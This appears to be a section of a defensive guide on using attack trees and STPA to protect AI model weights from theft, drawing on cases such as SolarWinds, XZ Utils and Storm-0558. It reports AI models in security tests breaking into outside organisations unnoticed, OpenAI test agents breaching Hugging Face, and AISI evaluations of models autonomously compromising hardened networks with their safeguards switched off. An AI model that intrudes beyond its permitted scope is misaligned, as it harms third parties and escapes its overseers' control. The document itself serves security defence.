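A more recent chain led to one of Anthropic's models, though not to its weights. According to Tom's Hardware, a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model, by guessing its online location. They had learned how Anthropic named earlier models through a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The intruders at Mercor had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. An analyst at Anthropic might well have listed "a contractor loses our data" and "somebody guesses an address" without seeing that the first makes the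 second easy.

### Paths outside the boundary

Russian state hackers attacked SolarWinds to reach the customers who used Orion, its program for monitoring networks. They planted software in the company's build system that swapped one source file while Orion was being compiled, so a review of the stored code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as an ordinary update. In December 2020 the company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

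Build tampering was already known, since the computer scientist Ken Thompson had described a version of it in 1984. But for most customers, the supplier's build system was outside the boundary. The example tree has the same gap. If the developer's inference hosts run a monitoring program with administrator rights, a poisoned update to that program would complete leaf H without any attack on the developer itself.

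A system's boundary can also change after the analysis. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of Affirmed's engineers. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and in 2021 the group captured a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. The device would not have belonged in an attack tree drawn before the purchase. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the stolen key but has no direct evidence.

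The clearest case at an AI developer is Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems, which Cathedral disclosed in October 2026. Cathedral is a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports Cathedral's account that its AI agents, working under Anthropic's programme for outside testers, got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration. By that account, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral argues in its draft report that this shows a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology.

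Anthropic confirmed the access but called it limited. It told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or weights (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

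Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed the draft for the *Post* and considered the problem significant. He said the risk from connected outside software is a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Neither side has shown whether these systems lead any closer to the weights. If they don't, a tree for weight theft could reasonably omit them. The tree would need to include an IT system that can reset an administrator's password, because that would lead to S. Internal messages might also help a thief choose which employee to approach for I. According to Anthropic, Cathedral turned to the suppliers only after the direct route failed, as one would expect of a thief who finds one branch well defended.

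### Paths that looked too expensive

Attackers may attempt attacks that seem too slow or laborious to worry about. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool maintained by an overworked volunteer. After more than two years of useful work, Jia Tan had become a trusted maintainer, and in early 2024 put a backdoor into two releases. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the standard program for remote logins.

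Any list of supply chain attacks would have included a malicious contributor. The XZ backdoor took two years of work, but it would have opened a vast number of servers, so the effort per victim was tiny. An analyst might still have judged the work prohibitive, especially for a single target. The connection between XZ and SSH was also missed. SSH does not itself need XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified SSH to work with another component, which loaded XZ.

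According to RAND, some senior experts have never come across certain attack tools, particularly those of well-funded states, or assume that the tools could not work. If such experts label an attack tree, they could give the path a real attacker would take a cost so high that it is ruled out.

The two known leaks of model weights also involve a wrong estimate of how difficult an attack would be, for a different reason. In February 2023 Meta began giving copies of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both companies had given out copies, so they presumably knew that somebody might pass one on.

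In the example, the $700,000 cost of taking the partner's copy is based on a break-in. An employee of the partner who already has the file can post it for nothing. That makes the partner's copy the cheapest target as well as the most likely one, so the developer would have identified the right branch but given it too low a priority. The estimate is also based on a thief who wants something in return, but neither leak appears to have made anyone money. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark. People used it despite the compression, and the watermark did not prevent the leak.

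### Steps that nobody knew

None of the cases above clearly involves an unknown step. This is weak evidence that such steps are rare, because investigators can describe only the steps they discover.

The theft of the 2016 key may have involved one. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was created and an attacker with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Together the hypotheses formed an OR gate with 46 branches, drawn by people who knew that a thief had reached the goal. Nine months later, they had not confirmed any of them. In September 2023, Microsoft had publicly named a file saved during a system crash as the most probable source. It never found such a file containing the key, and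 it did not correct the statement until March 2024.

RAND assumes that states have attack vectors still unknown to security experts, and it gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Its feasibility scores rate each vector alone, so they don't address missed connections, which explain much of what went wrong at Microsoft. RAND's recommended security levels reflect an attacker's skill at combining vectors only indirectly, through the advice of the experts it interviewed.

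Known attack steps can also become dangerous when an unfamiliar attacker uses them. The CyberWire reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Few attack trees would have included such agents among the attackers.

### Hindsight

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable, partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. This suggests that a competent team could have closed the attack path, but doesn't show that the team would have included it in an attack tree or graph beforehand.

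The first days of the investigation suggest that a team drawing an attack tree a year earlier might have missed the use of forged tokens. Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had used compromised devices or stolen credentials, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and learned nothing from them. These experts investigated the wrong methods first even though they had evidence of a real intrusion, which the team drawing the tree would not have had.

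After an intrusion, the attacker's path stands out from hundreds that would have looked equally plausible beforehand. Calling the consumer key a "missed connection" makes the mistake sound simpler than it was, because the team would have had to check every kind of key against every service to find the connection. In a fairer test, a team that did not know the outcome would draw the tree from documents dated before the intrusion. This would be difficult now, since most security experts know these cases.

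Lists of attack methods have the same bias. RAND's catalogue includes "access to secret material undermining a protocol", which describes the stolen key well. But RAND published the catalogue in 2024 and included most vectors on evidence that someone had already used them. A list compiled this way is almost certain to fit past intrusions, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will cover the next one.

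### Only detected intrusions leave a record

The US State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid for a premium service that logged every reading of an email, and had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual access. Few if any of the other victims had the logs. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this one could have been normal activity, but the department's staff investigated anyway. Microsoft then found that the intrusion had also affected 21 other organisations. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the XZ backdoor while looking into why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

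Intrusions recorded by the attacker's owner provide better evidence of what victims miss. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to The Deep View, none of the three had noticed. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident. Anthropic missed this incident at first despite having a written record of what the intruder did, whereas the victim of an ordinary thief has only its own logs.

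Undetected intrusions probably contain a larger share of unknown steps, because defenders tend to watch for the steps they know. A collection of cases also omits attacks that a tree predicted and a control blocked, since companies have little reason to publish them. The collection can therefore show how the models fail but not how often, which a controlled study can measure.

### Priorities, red teams and alarms on the file

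Analysts can use a tree to decide what to fix first even if it is incomplete, provided that the missing attacks are harder than those on the tree. If a missing attack is easier, the ranking is wrong. For example, the route through the build system is easier than all five attacks that the developer has compared, so even a correct ranking of those five would lead the developer to spend money on the wrong defenses.

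Red teams can supply some of the missing branches. Cathedral's test gave Anthropic at least one route to add to its attack models, and Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. But few companies would pay a red team to spend two years earning a volunteer programmer's trust, or let it poison a supplier's updates. Red teams are also limited by rules that a system's owner sets and a thief would ignore, as the dispute over Cathedral's conduct shows.

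The State Department's alert worked even though its designers didn't know about the consumer key, because it monitored access to the mailboxes rather than the routes an intruder might take to reach them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later recreated most of the attack and judged that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log the alert relied on. A developer could set a similar alert on the encrypted weights file in the storage bucket, because few programs have any reason to read that file. The alert would be less useful on an inference host, where the model's own software uses the weights all day.

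### Whether STPA escapes the same problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it to prevent accidents, and others have adapted it to security. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands each controller gives and the information it receives.
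3. For each command, ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon could lead to a loss.
4. Look for reasons why a controller might do that.

In the example, the loss is a usable copy of the weights outside the developer's control. One command is the key service's "decrypt this file", which is unsafe if the requester has no right to the file. The analyst can therefore write a rule that the key service must decrypt files only for sessions the login system issued, even without knowing how a thief might forge a session.

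That is an advantage. A similar rule for Microsoft's mail service would have led someone to ask how the service checked that a token was genuine. Comparing the tokens in use with those the identity system had issued would have exposed the forgeries, no matter how the thief got the key. But an analyst who didn't know about the shared list of keys might have accepted "it checks the signature" as sufficient.

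The XZ backdoor is a harder test for STPA, which can miss a controller just as an attack tree can miss a branch. To find the backdoor, the analyst would have had to list the volunteer who maintained a compression tool among the controllers of a login program that does not normally use that tool. A rule that servers may run only approved software would not have helped, because the maintainers of several Linux distributions had approved the releases that contained the backdoor.

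*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk by Comer and Young at an MIT workshop in March 2026, applied the method to protecting an AI data center from a state. They contrasted "threat first" analysis, which assesses an existing design, with a "goals and losses first" strategy, which guides the design. They started with a generic data center, aggressively removed steps and features it could do without, and defined how each remaining controller had to behave. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, special-purpose equipment, restricted physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible.

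The speakers report that the process helped executives agree on a strategy, and contrast two days of work with two months. They don't say how many threats it found or missed. They concede that accurate refinement requires subject-matter experts, so the method depends on what those experts know.

Much of the security in their design comes from removing the network, which leaves no bulk transfer for a thief to hide, however the thief got in. A team working from an attack tree could propose the same change if it were free to redesign the building and stop serving customers around the clock, since the design assumes users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. A backdoor like the one in XZ could still arrive inside the approved software, but it would have no connection for receiving commands or sending out the weights. The thief would then need to get the weights out on a drive, on a discarded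 chip or through a person leaving the site, and the analyst would still have to think of each of these routes.

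## Keeping trees and graphs up to date

An attack tree describes a system as it was when somebody drew the tree. If the example developer opens a second research cluster in March, the tree from January lacks a branch for it, even if the team checked that tree carefully. Old trees are easy to neglect because they don't look wrong. *SYNAT* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business keeps 241 attack trees in its security knowledge base and had not updated 77% of them in four years.

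### What goes out of date, and how fast

The structure of the tree changes least often, but a new cluster, a new partner or a supplier's program with administrator rights can add a whole branch. Software won't detect most of these changes, but they usually involve a contract or a budget request, so somebody in the company knows about them in advance.

Permissions change much faster. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) used about 100 snapshots to track the accounts that belong to programs in one organisation's Microsoft cloud for about a year. About 11,000 of these accounts held permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared later, so a graph from the first day would have lacked almost two-thirds of the accounts seen over the year.

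Of the new identities that Parisel could follow for long enough, 99.2% came to hold the same set of roles as one of the original identities. However, Parisel's method records how broadly a role applies but not which resources it covers, so a new identity with a familiar set of roles could still be the first that can read the weights.

Some identities also gain and lose privileges repeatedly. Parisel describes one that can only read data today but has at times had an owner's full control. An audit today would rate it low-risk, but Parisel would rate it by the highest level of privilege in its cycle. Parisel was most concerned about "ratchets", cycles in which at least one change has no direct reverse. In a group of about 1,200 identities, 132 had ratchets that recurred when Parisel varied the length of the observation period.

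The higher rating makes sense if the thief can wait. Suppose the example's packaging role can take on the deployment role only during release weeks. A graph collected in any other week would show no path from the build system to the weights, but a thief who already controlled the build identity could wait for the next release. Parisel studied only one organisation and did not check whether any ratchet had led to a security incident.

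The delay of hours to days that Pathak describes for newly disclosed flaws applies to detection rules that only compare version numbers. Rules that also check a machine's settings, such as whether a service is open to the internet, typically take several business days. These figures come from suppliers' public documents and typical industry practice, not from measurements.

Pathak proposes automatically generated rules, which took microseconds to match a flaw to a machine in tests with a real catalogue of flaws and an invented network. The rules can't match a flaw until the catalogue publishes it. They also have to be run whenever a machine is added, because a new server may have a flaw that has been public for years.

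### How AI changed the cost of an intrusion in 2026

The figures on the leaves can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

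AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) followed on 1 December. Zero Energy is a network with stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the model's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes.

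The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore affect some labels in the example much more than others:

| Leaf | Effect on cost and skill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E, H | Lower | Both are technical attacks on servers |
| S, C | Lower for some methods | A model might find a stored credential, but the test did not cover tricking staff |
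| P | Probably lower | The leaf includes an intrusion, but nobody has separated its cost from the rest |
| T | None | File size and the outbound limit still set the transfer time |
| I, M | None | Neither recruiting an insider nor carrying out a drive is a network attack |

Suppose the analyst responds by lowering the costs of E and H by 90%, to $40,000 and $60,000. The cheapest theft is then {H, T} at $260,000 instead of {S, T} at $500,000. The best first purchase also changes. Blocking S for $2 million used to raise the cost of the cheapest theft but would no longer affect it, while blocking T for $4 million would raise that cost to $700,000. The $7 million control cut stays the same.

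The test does not show how likely a model is to go unnoticed, so it informs only one of the two factors in the probability label. If H's 0.3 combines a 50% chance of getting in with a 60% chance of staying unnoticed, a model that always gets in would raise it to 0.6. {H, T} would then have a probability of 0.30 and overtake the partner's copy as the most likely theft. If the two chances are instead 75% and 40%, H would rise only to 0.4, and {H, T} would have a probability of 0.20, still below the partner's copy at 0.25. An analyst who recorded only the combined figure can't tell which case applies.

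The results may also change which attackers the developer has to consider. A run that costs $168 and takes a few hours is well within reach of RAND's lowest attacker class, OC1, which has $1,000 and several days. Amateurs can't simply switch off the safeguards on a model that OpenAI runs, but they can remove them from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the 32-step network. If that gap also holds for Zero Energy, amateurs could have a comparable model by about the middle of 2027. AISI has cautioned that its measurements of the gap do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

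Estimates of how fast models are improving have also gone out of date. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time an expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the tasks become about three times as long at the slower rate and about six times as long at the faster rate. A cost or skill label for a technical step therefore needs a date, and a label more than six months old is suspect.

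### A working routine

Each branch needs an owner who hears about changes early. The head of the storage team could own the storage branch, and whoever manages the partner's contract could own P. T appears in two branches, so it needs its own owner. Otherwise, the owners of those branches might give it different values.

The owners also need a list of events that require a review before the next scheduled one:

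| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| The developer makes a new copy of the weights, even a backup | Add a branch, and check which exit the copy's data would use |
| A supplier, contractor or newly bought company gets access | The boundary, and leaves S and H |
| Someone changes who can read or decrypt the weights | The queries on the identity graph |
| A vendor discloses a flaw in the key service or the inference software | E or H, and the generated attack graph |
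| The size of the model or the outbound limit changes | T |
| A public test or incident shows that a step is cheaper than its label | That leaf, and every attack that contains it |

Zero Energy was an event of the last kind. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the result.

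Software can collect the data for graphs on a schedule. Parisel's snapshots were three or four days apart on average, so they might not show a permission that somebody granted and withdrew between two snapshots. For the few roles that can read or decrypt the weights, the developer can rerun its queries whenever the cloud provider's log records a change.

A large identity graph may gain and lose thousands of edges between two collections, most of them irrelevant to the weights. Instead of comparing every edge, it is more useful to compare the answers to a few questions, such as which identities can read the decrypted weights and which others can reach one of those identities. If a path disappears, somebody should find out why, since the developer may have closed it or the scanner may have failed to log in to a machine on it. Each version of the graph should therefore record which machines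 and accounts the collection reached.

Red teams can check for paths that the routine missed. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which several AI models looked for ways to attack a test copy of the institute's research platform on AWS, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. For less than £150, one model found a five-step chain that led to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

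How the team used the models made a large difference. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest approach to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable. Experienced engineers spent so much time sorting the reports that this approach took the most labour. Letting a model attack the running system, alone or with a person approving each action, gave clearer results.

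The exercise also produced evidence on detection, which Zero Energy could not provide. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on credentials. The example developer could run a similar exercise from the build identity, with a dummy file as the target, and use the results to revise its detection figures.

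There is little evidence on how much staff time this takes. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, estimate that one manual threat-modelling session lasts 90 to 120 minutes, involves people from several teams, and usually has to be repeated for any substantial system. Their estimate covers drawing a model, and neither they, Parisel nor AISI give the hours needed to keep one current. If the example developer held a two-hour session with five people for each of its four branches every quarter, the sessions would take 160 hours of staff time a year, and following up their findings could easily take longer.

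### Drafting trees automatically

ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, drafts attack trees from a repository of source code:

1. A language model reads the code and configuration files and describes the system.
2. It writes a list of threats.
3. For each threat, a separate process draws an attack tree.
4. Another program matches each step to the most similar entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
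5. A language model suggests countermeasures.

Simple checks between the stages catch missing fields and references to components that don't exist. People can also correct the system description and the threats before the program draws the trees. Leo and colleagues tried the program on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel booking system, and compared it with asking the same model for the whole analysis in a single request. The quality scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good.

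| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Share of technique matches judged defensible | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Time (minutes) | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest produced far more steps than the single request, but only its trees scored higher. Its weakest part was the program that matches steps to techniques in the catalogue by comparing their wording. In one tree, it matched "insider holds permissions" to a technique for running code on a cloud service. In the single request, the language model named the techniques itself and was right more than twice as often.

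Language models also gave all these scores. Three rated each item, and a fourth could only confirm or lower the result. A model from another company gave higher scores when it rescored a sample, so the panel's scores were probably not too high. But all the models could miss the same attack, and the published scores do not rely on human expert review. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, generated the trees, so a current model would probably produce better ones.

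Two features of ThreatForest would cause trouble in a tree for weight theft. It draws a separate tree for each threat, so a stolen administrator session that served two threats would appear twice, and anyone who joined the trees would have to merge those leaves by hand. It also assigns each step a probability of success, based partly on how closely the step's wording resembles a catalogue entry. That resemblance is not evidence of how likely a thief is to succeed, so the analyst should discard these probabilities.

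SynAT, a program that Jiang and colleagues describe, instead builds attack trees from questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. A language model picks out the sentences that may describe an attack. A second model extracts the attacker's actions and the relations between them, and fixed rules assemble these into a tree. For instance, SynAT can turn a discussion of stolen login tokens into an OR gate over "access the computer" and "intercept the network traffic".

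On 5,070 posts, SynAT scored 81% for finding actions and 88% for finding relations, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Jiang and colleagues also list five flaws that programmers had discussed on the site between 13 and 809 days before the flaws were officially disclosed. SynAT could therefore suggest leaves before they appear in official catalogues. But the scores measure how well it recovers what a post contains, and a post about one program's login tokens may not mention every way to steal them.

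Leo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bhatia, Singhal and Jha tested language models directly on cloud systems and found that the models' success in identifying threats varied substantially with the wording of the request. A developer could therefore word the request in several ways and pool the answers.

### Why a new draft does not make a tree complete

A run costs $8 and takes ten minutes, so a developer could redraft its trees every night. This would help it notice changes in its code. If a draft contained a branch that the official tree lacks, the developer could add a new leaf or record why it left the branch out. These comparisons would not show that the official tree contains every attack.

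ThreatForest listed exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which suggests that the number reflects how the program works rather than how many threats each system faces. Leo and colleagues also report that the trees covered 98% of the catalogue's broad categories of attacker behaviour, but they calculated this from the technique matches, and their own panel rejected 71% of those. Even a correct figure would show only that each covered category had at least one step in the trees. The researchers also had no list of known threats, so they could not count the ones the program missed.

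The repository limits what the program can find. It may define the storage bucket and its permissions, but it is unlikely to cover the partner's staff or the searches at the door. A program that reads the same repository every night will probably miss the same attacks each time, so a hundred matching drafts are hardly better evidence of completeness than one draft.

Zero Energy shows what a review can miss. The network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, but two models still found a way through it in every completed run, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The setup error may have made this easier. A developer that had tested the same network with only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, and might have concluded there was no way in.
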